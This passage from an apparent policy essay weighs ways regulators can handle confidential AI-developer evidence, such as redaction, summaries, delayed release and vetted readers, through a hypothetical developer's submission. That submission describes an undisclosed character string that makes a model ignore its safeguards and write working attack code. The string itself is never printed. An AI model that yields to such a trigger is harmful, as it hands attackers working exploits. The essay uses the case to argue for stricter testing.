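Drafters could require a developer to mark each passage it wants withheld and explain what harm disclosure would cause and when that harm would end. Platforms already have to justify their redactions to the Commission under the DSA. Such a requirement creates paperwork for both sides and achieves little unless officials are willing to reject bad reasons. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not contested X's redactions.

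A public summary takes less work than redaction, but its author decides what to leave out. If Larkfield writes it, an official has to compare it with the full document. Redaction keeps more of the original wording, though a developer can black out embarrassing results along with dangerous ones.

Delayed release suits secrets that will stop being useful to attackers, such as details of a flaw that the developer will soon fix. But if the agency publishes the evidence only after settling the rule, critics can't respond to it before the decision.

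Vetted outside readers can check confidential material for the public. A drafter might ask two researchers with no financial ties to developers to sign a confidentiality agreement, read a developer's whole submission and publish their opinion of it. But few people have the skills to do this, and many of them have worked for developers or taken their funding. Each extra reader could also leak the material, and the public has to trust the readers' judgement.

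The strictest limit would forbid drafters from relying on evidence they haven't disclosed. This is hard to enforce, since an official could cite other evidence in the docket as the justification. It could also produce bad rules. If a developer showed an official in confidence that a required test doesn't work, the official would have to keep the test or reveal the flaw to attackers. The limit therefore needs an exception for details that are dangerous to publish, provided that vetted readers confirm them and the agency publishes the conclusion it drew.

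All of these limits might lead developers to share less, and nobody has measured by how much. The damage depends on what they stop sharing. In the earlier invented example, the drafter lost 25 on average if she believed a private claim, 15 if she heard nothing, and 10 if outsiders could rebut a public claim. Suppose a disclosure rule makes the developer stay silent half the time, whatever the true cost. Her average loss is then 12.5, half the 25 she loses by believing private claims. She can therefore tolerate some silence about costs, but not about a real flaw that only the developer has found, unless she has the legal power to demand the information.

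### Larkfield's submission

Suppose Larkfield sends the agency a second paper about clause 12, the proposed cyberattack test, and marks every page confidential. Larkfield first says that a certain string of characters makes its current model ignore its safeguards and write working attack code, and that the proposed test would miss this because it uses only ordinary requests. Larkfield also says that the test would cost $6 million per model, with $2.8 million for 20 engineers working 14 weeks at $10,000 each per week and $3.2 million for computing.

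| Limit | The vulnerability | The cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for secrecy | Attackers could use the string today | Rivals could learn what Larkfield pays for computing |
| Public summary | Some models have flaws that ordinary requests don't reveal | Not needed, because most of the estimate is public |
| Redaction | The string, and Larkfield's name until it fixes the flaw | The hourly price of computing |
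| Delayed release | Until the fix, with a review after 90 days | None |
| Vetted readers | Two security researchers reproduce the attack | An accountant checks the hourly price, if anyone disputes the computing total |
| Reliance on it | Allowed once the researchers confirm the flaw | Allowed only for the published figures |

The agency can now add unusual requests to the test and explain why, without publishing the string. Security groups can still argue about whether the new test is strict enough. Keeping the string secret could leave other developers unaware that they have the same flaw, so the agency should ask Larkfield to warn them privately or to let the agency do so.

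Once outsiders can read the cost estimate, the university team that finished the same test in five weeks can point out that 20 engineers working for five weeks would cost $1 million, not $2.8 million. If computing costs stay the same, the total falls to $4.2 million. The team doesn't need the hourly price of computing for this argument, so redacting it protects Larkfield's contract with its supplier without shielding an inflated estimate from criticism.

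Larkfield might withdraw the estimate rather than let the agency publish it. The agency would then have to use the university's figures, so Larkfield would have a reason to publish its own figures if its own are sound.
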